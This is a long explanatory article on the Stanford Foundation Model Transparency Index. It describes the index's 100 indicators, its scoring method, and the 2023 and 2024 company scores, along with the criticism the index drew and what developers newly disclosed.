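# The Foundation Model Transparency Index: how AI developers' scores changed from 2023 on, and why

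## What the index measures and how a company gets its score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) ranks AI companies by how much they tell the public about the models they build. A company's score is the number of questions, out of 100, on which it discloses enough. A Stanford-led team published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The average score rose from 37 to 58, then fell to 41. It is hard to tell from these averages whether companies became more open and then less so, because the team changed how it gathered information and, in 2025, rewrote most of the questions.

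A foundation model is a large AI model, such as GPT-4, Claude or Llama, that a developer trains on a broad mass of data and that other people then adapt to many uses. Building one takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, far more than using one, so a few companies build the models and thousands of others build products on top of them. Those other companies, along with researchers, regulators and ordinary users, depend on what the developers choose to disclose, which is sometimes very little. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper that launched the ranking, gives the example of OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in which the company declined to describe the model's size, hardware, training data or training method.

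### Who runs it

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), houses the project. The researchers come from Stanford, Princeton and MIT, and for the 2025 edition also from UC Berkeley. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists five advisers: the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, the law professor Daniel E. Ho of Stanford, the political philosopher Danielle Allen of Harvard, the economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT, and Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that develops public tests of AI models. They advise on what to measure, how to compute and present the scores, and how to report the findings to companies and policymakers. Some advisers have ties to the team. Ho is a senior fellow at HAI, and Narayanan has written a paper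 with several of the researchers.

The team also declares its members' current and past ties to industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, started a job at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. It states that the team had settled every score by then, that Klyman took no part afterwards, and that his co-author Rishi Bommasani reviewed his contributions. Percy Liang was once a postdoctoral researcher at Google, consulted for Microsoft until May 2023, and co-founded Together AI, which the team has never scored. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020, and Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024. Bommasani and Longpre had also both contributed to BLOOM, a model whose documentation counted towards Hugging Face's score in the 2023 edition.

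Probably the most important tie between the index and the companies it scores is that CRFM and HAI have partnerships with Google and IBM. IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest score any company has received. The authors say these partnerships did not affect the research or the scores. Outsiders can partly check this because the team publishes the answers and its reasons for each score. They can also see that Google, the other partner, scored 41, which is about average.

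### The 100 indicators

Each question, called an indicator, has a name, a short definition and notes on what a sufficient answer contains. The researchers drew up the original list from academic literature on AI transparency and public concerns about the technology, and asked outside researchers to comment. The indicators fall into three groups that follow a model from the resources used to build it to its use.

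| Group | What it covers | Number in 2023 and 2024 | Number in 2025 | One 2025 indicator: does the developer disclose... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | What goes into building the model: data, human labour, computing power, money | 32 | 34 | what the model cost to build? |
| Model | The model itself: its properties, abilities, risks and safeguards | 33 | 30 | how far its training data overlaps with its test questions? |
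| Downstream | Distribution and use: customers, usage rules, monitoring | 35 | 36 | its five largest government contracts for the model? |

The middle example concerns whether a model's training data contained the test questions. If it did, a high test score may reflect memory more than ability, and nobody outside the company can tell. None of the 13 companies scored in 2025 earned that point.

All indicators count the same, however few companies earn them. In 2025 every company earned the point for publishing its terms of use, while only IBM and a smaller firm, Writer, earned the point for stating what their models cost to build. Equal weighting also means that topics with more indicators count more toward the total. The 2025 list has nine indicators on computing power and its environmental effects and three on internal accountability, such as protection for whistleblowers. Someone who cares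 mainly about training data will learn more from the points for those indicators than from the total.

The index gives no partial credit. Bommasani and colleagues chose yes-or-no scoring because a single threshold leaves scorers less to disagree about. They concede that a company that barely meets the threshold gets the same point as one that explains everything, while one that falls just short gets the same zero as one that discloses nothing. In 2023, when an answer seemed to deserve half a point, they usually gave it the full point.

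### Transparency, openness and good conduct

Wan and colleagues distinguish transparency from openness, though people in AI often use the terms interchangeably. Transparency is public access to information. Openness is public access to at least the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and needed to run the model. A company can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, without disclosing where the training data came from.

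Releasing a model's weights satisfies one of the 100 indicators in the 2025 list. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba release their weights and scored 32 and 26, while the company Writer keeps its flagship model's weights closed and scored 72. Open developers have scored higher on average than closed ones in every edition, mostly because they disclose more about upstream matters, but there are large exceptions, including some of the best-known open models.

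A high score also doesn't mean that a company behaves well. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme example, based on a 2023 indicator about the wages of data labourers, the people who label and write training material. A company that disclosed paying them one cent an hour would earn the point, while one that paid $20 an hour without disclosing it would not. The researchers defend this by arguing that outsiders have to know the wage before they can object to it. That seems right, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to which company to admire.

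### From disclosure to score

Scoring starts with the choice of one flagship model for each developer (the company, or in one case the collaboration, that builds the model). The index uses a single model because a developer may treat its models differently. OpenAI, for instance, published the weights of Whisper, a speech model, but not those of GPT-4. In 2023 the researchers chose the flagships. Since 2024 participating companies have chosen their own, under guidance to consider the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. The score goes to the company, but most of the evidence concerns that one model, which may change between editions. OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 scores are based on GPT-4, and its 2025 score is based on o3.

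Next the team gathers the evidence. For the first edition, it searched the companies' public documents. For the second, it asked companies to write transparency reports that answer the indicators one by one. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that a search can miss information, that scattered documents often address an indicator only indirectly, and that a report lets a company disclose new information. The 2025 edition used both methods, with seven companies preparing their own reports and the team preparing reports for six more.

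Two researchers then score each indicator for each company independently. They agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 decisions in 2023, on 85.3% of 1,400 in 2024, and on 89.4% of 1,300 in 2025. Raw agreement flatters scorers a little, because two people who handed out points at random would also agree quite often. For 2023 the authors therefore report Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance and divides what remains by the most that was possible:

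κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result was 0.67, which researchers conventionally call substantial. Since the observed agreement was 85.2%, this result implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 55% of the time.

The scorers initially disagreed on about 15 points per company in the first two editions and about 11 in the third. They discussed each disagreement until they settled on a single score, so these figures do not measure the error in the published totals. They are still a reason not to read much into a gap of two or three points between companies ranked next to each other.

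The company then sees its provisional scores and can contest them. In 2023, only information public by 15 September counted. Eight of the ten companies disputed scores, an average of 8.75 each, and gained an average of 1.25 points. By 2025, this stage was closer to a negotiation over wording and content. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in.

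Last, the team publishes the scores and the reports behind them. Since 2024, companies have checked their own reports before release. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects all 13 reports from the latest edition.

### One point, from answer to award

Stanford CRFM's 2025 *IBM Transparency Report* shows how a company's answer is revised and scored. Developers often collect training text with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them. One upstream indicator covers the crawler's name and how website owners can opt out. The report includes more than one version of IBM's answer. One version ends with the crawler's name, IBMCrawlerBot. The revised version gives the name and says that site owners can opt out through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. According to the scorers'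 note, the point is for disclosing the name and the opt-out method, including whether and how the company respects robots.txt. IBM got the point, as it did for all 34 upstream indicators that year.

The next indicator in the same report covers which of the developer's own products supply usage data, such as customers' prompts, for training. IBM earned this point too, by answering that it does not train its Granite models on prompts from watsonx, its AI platform for businesses. Since 2023, the general rule has been to award the point when a company states plainly that it does not do something, because that gives the public the information the indicator covers. In 2025, Wan and colleagues extended the idea to companies that lack a figure because a supplier holds it. If a developer trains on a rented cloud and cannot say how much energy it used, it can earn the point by saying so and naming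 the cloud company.

The index distinguishes between a company saying it doesn't do something and a company declining to disclose whether it does. In 2025 Amazon wrote that it does not publicly disclose a versioning protocol (the rules for numbering and retiring versions) for its Nova models, and it got no point for that answer. The 2023 rules are less clear on this. Bommasani and colleagues list as a limitation that they awarded points to developers who explicitly stated that they do not share information on an indicator, and they note that companies could game the ranking this way.

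The scoring procedure has no step for checking whether an answer is true. In 2024 IBM stated that it had trained Granite on 2.5 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. According to the note in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the figure had to be in sensible units and precise to one significant digit. IBM earned the point because its figure met that standard, and the scorers did not verify the number of tokens. Anyone can check a few of the indicators, such as whether a company has put its weights or terms of use online. For most of the others, the scorers rely on what the company tells them. The risk of public embarrassment may keep companies honest, but it is a much weaker check than an audit.

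### How a ranking is supposed to change behaviour

The index's creators have always presented it as a way to get companies to disclose more, as well as a measure of how much they disclose. Bommasani and colleagues explained in 2024 how they expect a score to help. It would draw attention to what companies keep to themselves, making it easier for journalists, investors, customers and lawmakers to press them. It would also turn a vague demand for transparency into specific targets, and give employees who already favour disclosure something to show their managers.

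The last of these rests on a guess. In the 2023 paper, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that some companies are silent on some topics because nobody there has ever asked whether to speak. If so, a list of 100 questions with reasons attached could be enough to get an answer from a responsible-AI team. But the list seems unlikely to do much without outside pressure if a company has already considered the matter and decided that secrecy is in its interest.

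The same paper warns that the incentive can have unwanted effects. Companies might earn the easy points while neglecting the important questions, or use a good score to resist regulation. Large firms with more lawyers and documentation staff can also answer more easily than small ones. The authors considered the first edition valuable in itself, for policymakers among others, but believed that a lasting effect would require further editions, which can measure and acknowledge a company's improvement over time.

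## October 2023: ten companies scored on what they had already published

The team released the first edition on 18 October 2023. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had launched GPT-4 and declined to explain how it had built the model, giving competition and safety as its main reasons. Rishi Bommasani, one of the paper's two lead authors, saw this as part of a wider decline in openness. In an interview for Lazzaro's *AI’s big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs* (2023), he said that deep learning had succeeded in the 2010s because researchers openly shared datasets, models and code. By 2023 many top labs no longer released their models, even more kept their datasets to themselves, and some widely used models had no paper.

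Bommasani and colleagues argue that social media platforms' secrecy about how they moderated content and shared user data contributed to the massacres of Rohingya in Myanmar and to the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. They wanted to measure secrecy in AI before it led to similar harm.

Lawmakers were also writing rules at the time. The European Parliament had adopted its position on the EU's AI Act in June 2023, and the White House had secured voluntary commitments from AI companies over the summer. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Bommasani says he hoped European negotiators would learn from the scores what companies were not disclosing. He also responds to the objection that disclosure would hurt companies competitively, saying the team had tried to choose questions that companies could mostly answer without revealing commercial secrets.

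### Ten companies and a search engine

The researchers picked ten companies for their influence and variety, and because they were established enough to score again later. They left out important developers in East Asia, often because those companies had published too little to score. So the first edition's average probably overstates the industry's openness.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models, received the score for BLOOMZ, although it did not build the model alone. BLOOMZ came out of BigScience, an open research collaboration that Hugging Face started and led.

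The researchers first compiled each company's main documents, such as technical papers, terms of use and developer guides. They then used Google to search the company's website for the model's name combined with keywords for each indicator. To find out how much energy OpenAI had used, for example, they searched openai.com for "gpt-4 energy". According to Stanford CRFM's 2023 paper, they read the first ten results, using a private browser window so that their search history would not affect the results. Once they found a piece of evidence that settled the score, they archived it and stopped searching. If they still knew too little about how a company distributed its model, they tried the product itself.

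Kevin Klyman, the other lead author, told Stanford HAI that if this process found nothing on an indicator, the company had not been transparent about it. That is a reasonable standard for information meant for the public, since few people would search so hard. But it means a company gets the same score whether it kept a fact secret or published it in a long paper where the researchers missed it, and critics later claimed to have found facts missed in this way.

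Each company then had two business weeks to contest its provisional scores. Because of the 15 September cut-off, it couldn't gain points by disclosing new information. Google and AI21 Labs did not object. Based on Bommasani and colleagues' figures, the other eight companies' objections raised the average score of all ten by only one point.

### The scores

The average was 37 out of 100.

| Company | Flagship model | Weights public? | Upstream points (of 32) | Total (of 100) |
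|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | Yes | 14 | 54 |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | Yes | 21 | 53 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | No | 7 | 48 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 16 | 47 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | No | 6 | 40 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | No | 5 | 36 |
| Cohere | Command | No | 3 | 34 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | No | 0 | 25 |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 | No | 0 | 21 |
| Amazon | Titan Text | No | 0 | 12 |

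Some early coverage reported slightly different scores. A Reuters story that Price (2023) excerpted in *Stanford Researchers Issue AI Transparency Report, Urge Tech Companies to Reveal More* gave Meta, OpenAI and Amazon one point less each.

Amazon scored 12 partly because of timing. As Lazzaro points out, Titan Text was still in private preview, so Amazon had not yet released it generally. Inflection-1 was also unavailable to outside developers, although the public could talk to Inflection's chatbot, Pi.

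The gap between open and closed developers was widest in the upstream scores, which cover what goes into a model. The three companies that had released their models' weights earned 53% of the upstream points, while the other seven earned 9%. On distribution and use, the two groups earned 49% and 43%.

### Where companies disclosed least

Companies earned 20% of the available points on data, 17% on data labour, 17% on computing power and 11% on impact, which covers who uses a model and how it affects them.

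The labour figure would have been even lower without BLOOMZ, whose developers scored six of the seven points, partly because volunteers had supplied data and the project described their work. The other nine companies scored six points between them, out of a possible 63. Most did not disclose who employed the people labelling their data, where those people lived or how much they were paid.

Meta and Stability AI each earned four of the seven points for computing power, and no other company earned more than one. No company gave a precise enough figure for the computation it had used in training, which surprised the authors because several had published enough for outsiders to estimate it.

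Impact was the lowest-scoring area in the index, and no company earned more than one of the seven available points. None disclosed how many people its model affected, which industries or countries used it, or how someone harmed by it could seek redress. Companies may prefer to keep this information private, or they may not have it. A firm that sells access to its model can count its direct customers but may not know how many people use the products those customers build.

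No company earned the points for identifying who had created its training data, or for disclosing the data's copyright and licence status. Several companies were in court over copyright at the time, which gave them a reason not to disclose this information. The text of "The Foundation Model Transparency Index" also says that no company disclosed measures to reduce copyright problems, but the paper's table gives BLOOMZ that point.

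Companies did better on matters that help to sell or support a product. They earned 85% of the points for notices such as telling users they were dealing with an AI system, and 62% for describing what their models could do, but 24% for risks. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) found that only two of the ten disclosed something as basic as the size of their model.

### Why 82 mattered more to the authors than 54

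At least one company had earned the point for 82 of the 100 indicators, and at least two had for 71. Bommasani and colleagues took this as evidence that companies could disclose far more than they did. If one company publishes a fact and stays in business, they reasoned, a rival could probably publish the same fact about its own model without serious damage. Companies could get well beyond Meta's score of 54 by copying one another. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that companies should aim for "80, 90, or possibly 100" and not treat Meta as the goal.

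This is a good argument against a company that calls disclosure impossible, but it is weaker as a prediction of how much disclosure would harm a particular company. Eleven of the 82 indicators were met by only one company, and for at least five of those it was Hugging Face, with BLOOMZ. These included the sources of the training data and the countries where data labourers worked. An open research collaboration has little to lose by publishing such things, but OpenAI might have had a lot to lose, because it was selling access to GPT-4 and defending itself against copyright suits.

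In their advice to policymakers, Stanford CRFM's researchers explain that a company that discloses more about its model's risks than its rivals do may attract trouble from investors or regulators, and they give this as a reason to require disclosure from everyone. One company's disclosure therefore doesn't show that another could safely disclose the same thing on its own. But the 82 indicators that at least one company met do show that most of the questions had answers a developer could find and write down. If the questions had been impossible to answer, a low average would have been meaningless.

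### How companies and the press reacted

All ten companies replied to the researchers, and several arranged calls to discuss their scores. The team had promised to keep this correspondence private, and Bommasani would not tell Lazzaro how Amazon had responded to its score of 12. The researchers encouraged the companies to publish their own responses.

Journalists mostly treated the scores as exam results. Lazzaro wrote that everyone had failed, and Stanford CRFM's list of press coverage includes a headline from the engineering body IEEE that also described the top AI companies as failing. The New York Times, Reuters, The Atlantic and The Verge covered the index too. The exam comparison is a bit misleading, because the index has no pass mark and Meta's score of 54 means only that it met 54 of the researchers' criteria. But the comparison made the story easy to tell, and the researchers wanted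 publicity.

Tech Policy Press' *Looking Beyond the Black Box* presented the index as a resource for governments and civil society groups that want to hold AI companies to account. Two years later, Wan and colleagues wrote that the first edition's main effect was to engage people outside the companies, including lawmakers, and that the 2024 edition had a more direct effect on how companies worked.

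### Does GPT-4 deserve 48?

The most detailed criticism came from people who wanted more transparency. On 26 October, eight days after the launch, Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published a critique on the blog of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds open models. They acknowledged that they had a stake in the matter, because each had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to an institution that had.

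Their main complaint is that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Their best example is GPT-4. In their view, OpenAI had published nothing of substance about how it made the model, yet GPT-4 earned half the points for methods, half those for basic facts about the model, and 48 points in total. BLOOMZ, whose builders had released both the weights and the training data, got only five points more. The critics write that a transparency index designed by researchers would have given GPT-4 zero.

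OpenAI closed much of the gap with its policies and safety documents. It earned 80% of the points for usage policy, compared with 20% for BLOOMZ, and 57% of the points for risks, where BLOOMZ earned none. The critics object that many of these questions suit a company running an online service but make no sense for a model that anyone can download. They count more than ten such questions. One indicator covers whether users get an explanation when the developer acts against them for breaking its rules. Another covers the share of applications in each market sector. Hugging Face could learn this only by monitoring people who had downloaded the model, which the critics would consider a breach of trust. They also argue that writing about possible harms is not a form of transparency, and compare it to a gun company handing out pamphlets on firearm injuries.

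The Stanford CRFM researchers had anticipated part of this criticism. In their paper, they explain that they deliberately included distribution and use because AI affects people most directly there and earlier work on documentation had neglected this area. They argue that an open developer can be fully transparent by stating how far it monitors use, and that the platforms hosting its model could supply figures. In their launch post, *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, they acknowledge that closed developers can satisfy many of the indicators more easily, but point out that the open developers still scored higher. According to EleutherAI, they also told the critics privately that they would give points to a developer that disclosed that it does not store or sell user data.

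The case for the index's scope is better than the critics' case against it. Someone whose account a company has closed has good reason to ask about its appeals process, and whether the company publishes one is a question about transparency. The critics use "transparency" as machine-learning researchers do, to mean that others can inspect and reproduce the work, which is also a legitimate use. I don't think the pamphlet comparison accurately describes what a risk report can do, since a developer that tests its own model may know things about it that nobody else does.

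Scoring developers on questions that don't apply to them is a flaw, however. A developer could earn such a point by stating that it doesn't monitor or ban users, but BigScience had no reason to publish statements like that before anyone asked. By the time Hugging Face saw the questions, the September deadline had passed. If the researchers had dropped ten questions on which BLOOMZ scored nothing, it would have scored 53 out of 90, or 59%. Llama 2 might also have gained from this correction, so it is hard to tell which model would have come first.

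The critics are also persuasive about weights. They calculate that releasing a model's weights and training data, which they consider the two most fundamental steps, is worth three points out of 100. The index's authors replied that developers who release their weights score on six indicators. But GPT-4 earned five of those six with its weights closed, so the release itself added one point. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023) adds that outsiders can't verify most of what a closed developer claims. Since the scorers didn't verify those claims either, a release that lets others check seems worth more than one point.

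### The disputed score for BLOOMZ

The critics rescored BLOOMZ and gave it 85 instead of 53. Part of the difference comes from questions they consider unfair, and part from what they call factual errors. For instance, they say the BLOOMZ paper names the owner of the computers used for training, but the researchers gave no point for this. They also say BLOOMZ should have received at least seven points because its licence sets out who may use the model and for what.

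Some of these complaints may well be correct. The researchers' keyword searches for BLOOMZ covered only the BigScience website, so they relied on a short list of documents for anything published elsewhere. But the critics overstate the problem when they suggest that academic papers didn't count. The list, which Stanford CRFM printed in an appendix, includes four papers on BLOOMZ, the earlier BLOOM model and their training data.

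The index team and its critics also disagree about which model the evidence describes. BigScience had documented BLOOM very thoroughly, then trained it on additional data to make BLOOMZ. The index team accepted that the project had taken important steps to record who created BLOOM's data and under what licence, but found no equivalent for the added data. The critics reply that the BLOOMZ documentation links to those details, and that BLOOM was the project's real flagship. Scoring BLOOM would probably have avoided some of this argument.

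The critique also contained errors. The version in Lambert's newsletter gives BLOOMZ a corrected score of 87 and claims that the index did not reward open weights. EleutherAI's later text lowers the score to 85 and expresses regret for overlooking the point the index gives for full access to the model. The newsletter version also says that BLOOMZ lost points for not disclosing its data workers' pay and location, although the published table gives it both points, and the later text drops that passage. Both versions say that the paper omits how much scores changed after companies objected, but the paper reports the average change.

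The journal version of the paper, published in February 2025, has the same BLOOMZ results in every major area as the 2023 version, so the researchers evidently did not accept the rescoring. An outsider would have to check each disputed point to know the right total, but 53 looks too low and 85 looks like the most favourable reading.

### One total for a hundred questions

The critics' last major objection is to having a total at all. A single ranking hides that OpenAI and Hugging Face were open about very different things. It also gives extra weight to any topic the researchers happened to split into several questions. For example, there are separate indicators for describing a model's limitations, demonstrating them and having a third party evaluate them, which the critics regard as three levels of one answer. They also wanted error bars to reflect how often the scorers initially disagreed.

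The researchers published the results for each area and every individual score, so a careful reader could see what the total concealed. Most readers of a ranking are less careful, as the headlines showed. But the total also attracted attention, an advantage that critics don't give it much credit for. A table of a thousand separate decisions would probably not have reached the New York Times. Lambert reports that Shayne Longpre, who co-wrote the index, privately acknowledged flaws in the method and said the team had preferred to do something about transparency despite them. That account is second-hand, but it fits what the researchers wrote about their own limitations.

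A total score also gives companies something to optimise. The critics predicted a "pay-to-win game" in which large firms would hire people to write a document for every indicator without revealing anything useful, while small research groups fell behind. Bommasani and colleagues had warned of gaming from the start and advised readers to use other measures alongside the index, but they added that large firms have an advantage only in the 2025 journal version.

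The 2023 scores show little sign that larger companies had an advantage. Amazon came last and Google fifth, while an open research collaboration came within a point of first place. But the researchers scored documents that the developers had published before seeing the questions, so no company had been able to hire people to answer them.

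## May 2024: companies write their own reports and scores rise

The team published the second edition on 21 May 2024, seven months after the first, using the same 100 indicators and the same threshold for each point. This time, it asked companies to submit reports answering each indicator and let them include information they had never made public. The average score rose from 37 to 58, and all eight returning developers gained points.

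About two-thirds of the rise came from new information that companies released in reply to a questionnaire. The rise was real, since the public did learn this information, but the new average is a poor guide to what companies publish without being asked.

### Asking instead of searching

Bommasani and colleagues had put a lot of work into searching for information about developers' models. They expected companies to do this better, since a developer knows its own model best and has a strong incentive to present it well.

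The new method could also lower a company's score. In 2023 the researchers several times found evidence for a point in documents that the company itself hadn't thought sufficient. In 2024 they gave a company a zero for a point if it said nothing about it. They also required explicit statements, so a developer that trained on its own machines had to say that it owned them to earn the point, even if it thought this was obvious.

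The questionnaire fitted a proposal that several of the same researchers made in early 2024 for developers to publish regular transparency reports in a fixed format, so that readers could find the facts in one place and compare companies. Social media platforms already publish similar reports about rule-breaking and government requests for user data. The White House's voluntary commitments and a code of conduct from the G7, a group of rich democracies, both called for reports on AI models but were vague about the contents. The researchers offered their 100 indicators as a precise list of what to include. *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* (Bernard, 2024) discussed the idea in March, when companies had already sent the team their first answers.

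Bommasani and colleagues call the reports they published in May "rudimentary" versions of the ones they had proposed. Each covers one model at one date, and no company had committed to writing another. Stanford CRFM (2024) recommended that developers publish a report for every major model.

### Fourteen of nineteen take part

In December 2023 and January 2024 the team wrote to leaders at 19 developers, and 14 agreed to prepare reports. 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI did not take part.

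Cohere and Inflection scored 34 and 21 in the first edition, so their absence raised the 2024 average. It would have been 54 if the team had carried over their old scores. Under the new rules, a company that expected to do badly could avoid a low score by not taking part, which had been impossible when the researchers gathered the information themselves.

Six developers joined: Adept, IBM, Microsoft and Writer from the United States, Aleph Alpha from Germany and Mistral from France. Hugging Face returned with different partners, and the index scored StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, instead of BLOOMZ. Hugging Face shared the score with ServiceNow, a software company, and BigCode, a collaboration that the two companies support.

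Some developers told the researchers they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were. CIO Dive, which writes for the executives who buy such products, reported this as a sign that buyers have bargaining power. Other developers said they told their customers much more than they could share publicly. AI21 Labs, for example, wrote that its contracts barred it from publishing how it protected its data labourers, but that customers could see the details under a confidentiality agreement. AI21 Labs got no point for this because the index counts only public information.

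Several companies also asked the team to mark some indicators "not applicable" because of how they did business, but the yes-or-no scoring did not allow this. Critics at EleutherAI had raised a similar problem on behalf of open developers the previous October. The team kept the old indicators anyway so that readers could compare the two editions.

### Two months of talks over the scores

The companies chose their flagship models and sent in their reports in February. The researchers scored the reports in March and returned the results, which the companies spent April contesting by email and in video meetings.

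A company could now overturn a zero by disclosing the missing fact, whereas before it had to point to something already public. For example, if it had stated the type of chips it used to train its model but not the number, it could supply the number and earn the point. The team also learned from the exchange that companies had often misread the indicators, and it began to consider splitting some of them into clearer parts.

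Stanford CRFM put all 14 final reports online. They are often more informative than the scores because they include useful answers that fell short of the threshold.

### The scores

| Developer | Flagship model | Weights public? | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode/Hugging Face/ServiceNow | StarCoder | Yes | 53 | 85 | +32 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | No | 25 | 75 | +50 |
| Aleph Alpha | Luminous Supreme | No | – | 75 | – |
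| IBM | Granite | No | – | 64 | – |
| Microsoft | Phi-2 | Yes | – | 62 | – |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Yes | 54 | 60 | +6 |
| Stability AI | Stable Video Diffusion | Yes | 47 | 58 | +11 |
| Writer | Palmyra-X | No | – | 56 | – |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | Yes | – | 55 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | No | 36 | 51 | +15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | No | 48 | 49 | +1 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | No | 40 | 47 | +7 |
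| Amazon | Titan Text Express | No | 12 | 41 | +29 |
| Adept | Fuyu-8B | Yes | – | 33 | – |

The eight returning developers gained 19 points on average, with a median gain of 13. AI21 Labs, the Hugging Face group and Amazon accounted for almost three-quarters of the total gain. The six newcomers averaged 57.5, about a point less than the returning developers.

News reports emphasised different results from this table. The Decoder's *AI companies make progress on AI transparency* emphasised the general improvement, while Asia Business Daily's *‘GPT-4·Gemini Ultra’ AI Transparency Ranks Low* focused on two of the best-known models, which ranked eleventh and twelfth. Companies also cited the scores. AI21 Labs' *AI21 receives a top score on Stanford University Transparency Index* (2024) claimed the highest score of any commercial general-purpose language model, although Aleph Alpha's Luminous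 also scored 75.

Open developers lost nearly all of their lead over closed ones. In 2023, the three companies with public weights averaged 51 and the other seven averaged 31. In 2024, the averages were 59 and 57. This was partly because Adept, which had released its model's weights, came last, and partly because closed developers had more left to disclose. Newly disclosed information made up roughly half the points of three closed developers, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

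Some of the most prominent developers were among the least forthcoming. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, had a median score 12 points below that of the scored members of the AI Alliance, a coalition that often argues for releasing model weights. Of the four founders, only Microsoft scored above the average.

### What companies disclosed for the first time

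All 14 companies disclosed something new. Scores rose most in computing power, from 17% of the available points in 2023 to 51%. Six companies newly disclosed how much computation they had used, four how long they had spent building the model, four how much energy they had consumed and two how much carbon they had emitted. Bommasani and colleagues had thought this might be one of the hardest areas in which to get companies to disclose more, because figures on environmental impact can create legal liability.

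| Area | Share of points earned, 2023 | Share of points earned, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on how the model itself behaves | 23% | 69% |
| Usage policy | 44% | 57% |
| Computing power | 17% | 51% |
| Data labour | 17% | 50% |
| Data | 20% | 34% |
| Impact | 11% | 15% |
| Outside access to training data | 20% | 7% |

Writer reported that it trained Palmyra-X on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, using 8.2 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitting 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. It also reported a total of 910,000 chip-hours, about half the 1.8 million that 1,024 chips would accumulate by running continuously for 74 days. This discrepancy, which did not affect Writer's score, may mean that half the chips were idle on average or that one of the numbers is wrong.

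AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. A model card is a standard document that summarises what a model can do, how its developer tested it and where it fails. Aleph Alpha and Stability AI substantially changed their existing cards.

Aleph Alpha also described its data labourers for the first time. They were all its own employees, working in Germany and protected by German labour law. This was a real addition, though probably an easy one to make, since a company with nothing embarrassing to report about its workers can earn several points with a few sentences.

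Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) shows most clearly what made up a very large gain. The company's upstream score rose from 0 of 32 points in 2023 to 21 in 2024, all for new disclosures. It revealed that Jurassic-2 has 60 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and that it trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens. The training data came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, two websites used by scientists and programmers, and a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Training took eight weeks and emitted 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

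Other points were easier to earn. AI21 Labs got six, as many as Meta's entire gain, for one paragraph explaining that it monitors accounts, warns or suspends users who break its rules and lets them dispute the decision. The paragraph counted towards indicators on enforcing the usage policy, giving users reasons, hearing appeals, enforcing the rules on the model's behaviour, monitoring use and offering redress for harm. It does address most of those matters, but the six points also support the critics' complaint that the index splits topics into several indicators.

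The company got at least five more points for reporting that something did not exist or had not happened, such as government inquiries about the model. One such answer was "No data augmentation is involved", meaning that no altered or artificial examples were added to the training data. But its answer on human labour, which also earned a point, describes outside organisations working in the "filtering and augmentation phases". The two answers seem to contradict each other. There may be an innocent explanation, but nothing in the published notes indicates that the scorers asked for one.

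### What stayed closed

Developers disclosed more, but some large gaps remained. On 96 of the 100 indicators, up from 82, at least one developer earned the point. No developer earned it on the other four, which all concern the effects of a model once people are using it: how many people it affects, which parts of the economy and which countries use it, and the developer's usage statistics.

AI21 Labs did try to answer these four indicators, and a fifth on the number of applications, using the same paragraph for each. It wrote that its customers had built thousands of applications, that millions of people used them every day, and that it had customers in more than 30 countries. It got no points for any of the five. "Thousands" and "millions" are vague, but an outsider still learns something from the paragraph. Twelve of the 59 new disclosures in the company's report earned no points, so its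 score slightly understates how much it revealed.

Many developers lacked figures on how people used their models, but they could more easily find out what data they had trained on. Developers still earned only 34% of the points for data on average, and six earned two or fewer out of ten. Only StarCoder's developers earned the points for describing who had created the data, its copyright status, its licences and the personal information it contained.

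Outsiders' access to the data was the only area in which the score fell, from 20% to 7%. It has two indicators, one for letting outsiders query the data and one for giving them direct access. The 2024 score amounts to two points, both of which went to StarCoder, whose developers earned every upstream point. In 2023, ten companies had earned four points between them. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the decline to legal risk, because a company that opens its data may reveal copyrighted, private or illegal material. Legal risk is a good explanation of why the score is so low, but a less convincing one of the fall, which is only two points and could have come from a single company switching to a different flagship model. Aleph Alpha said it refused access because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use.

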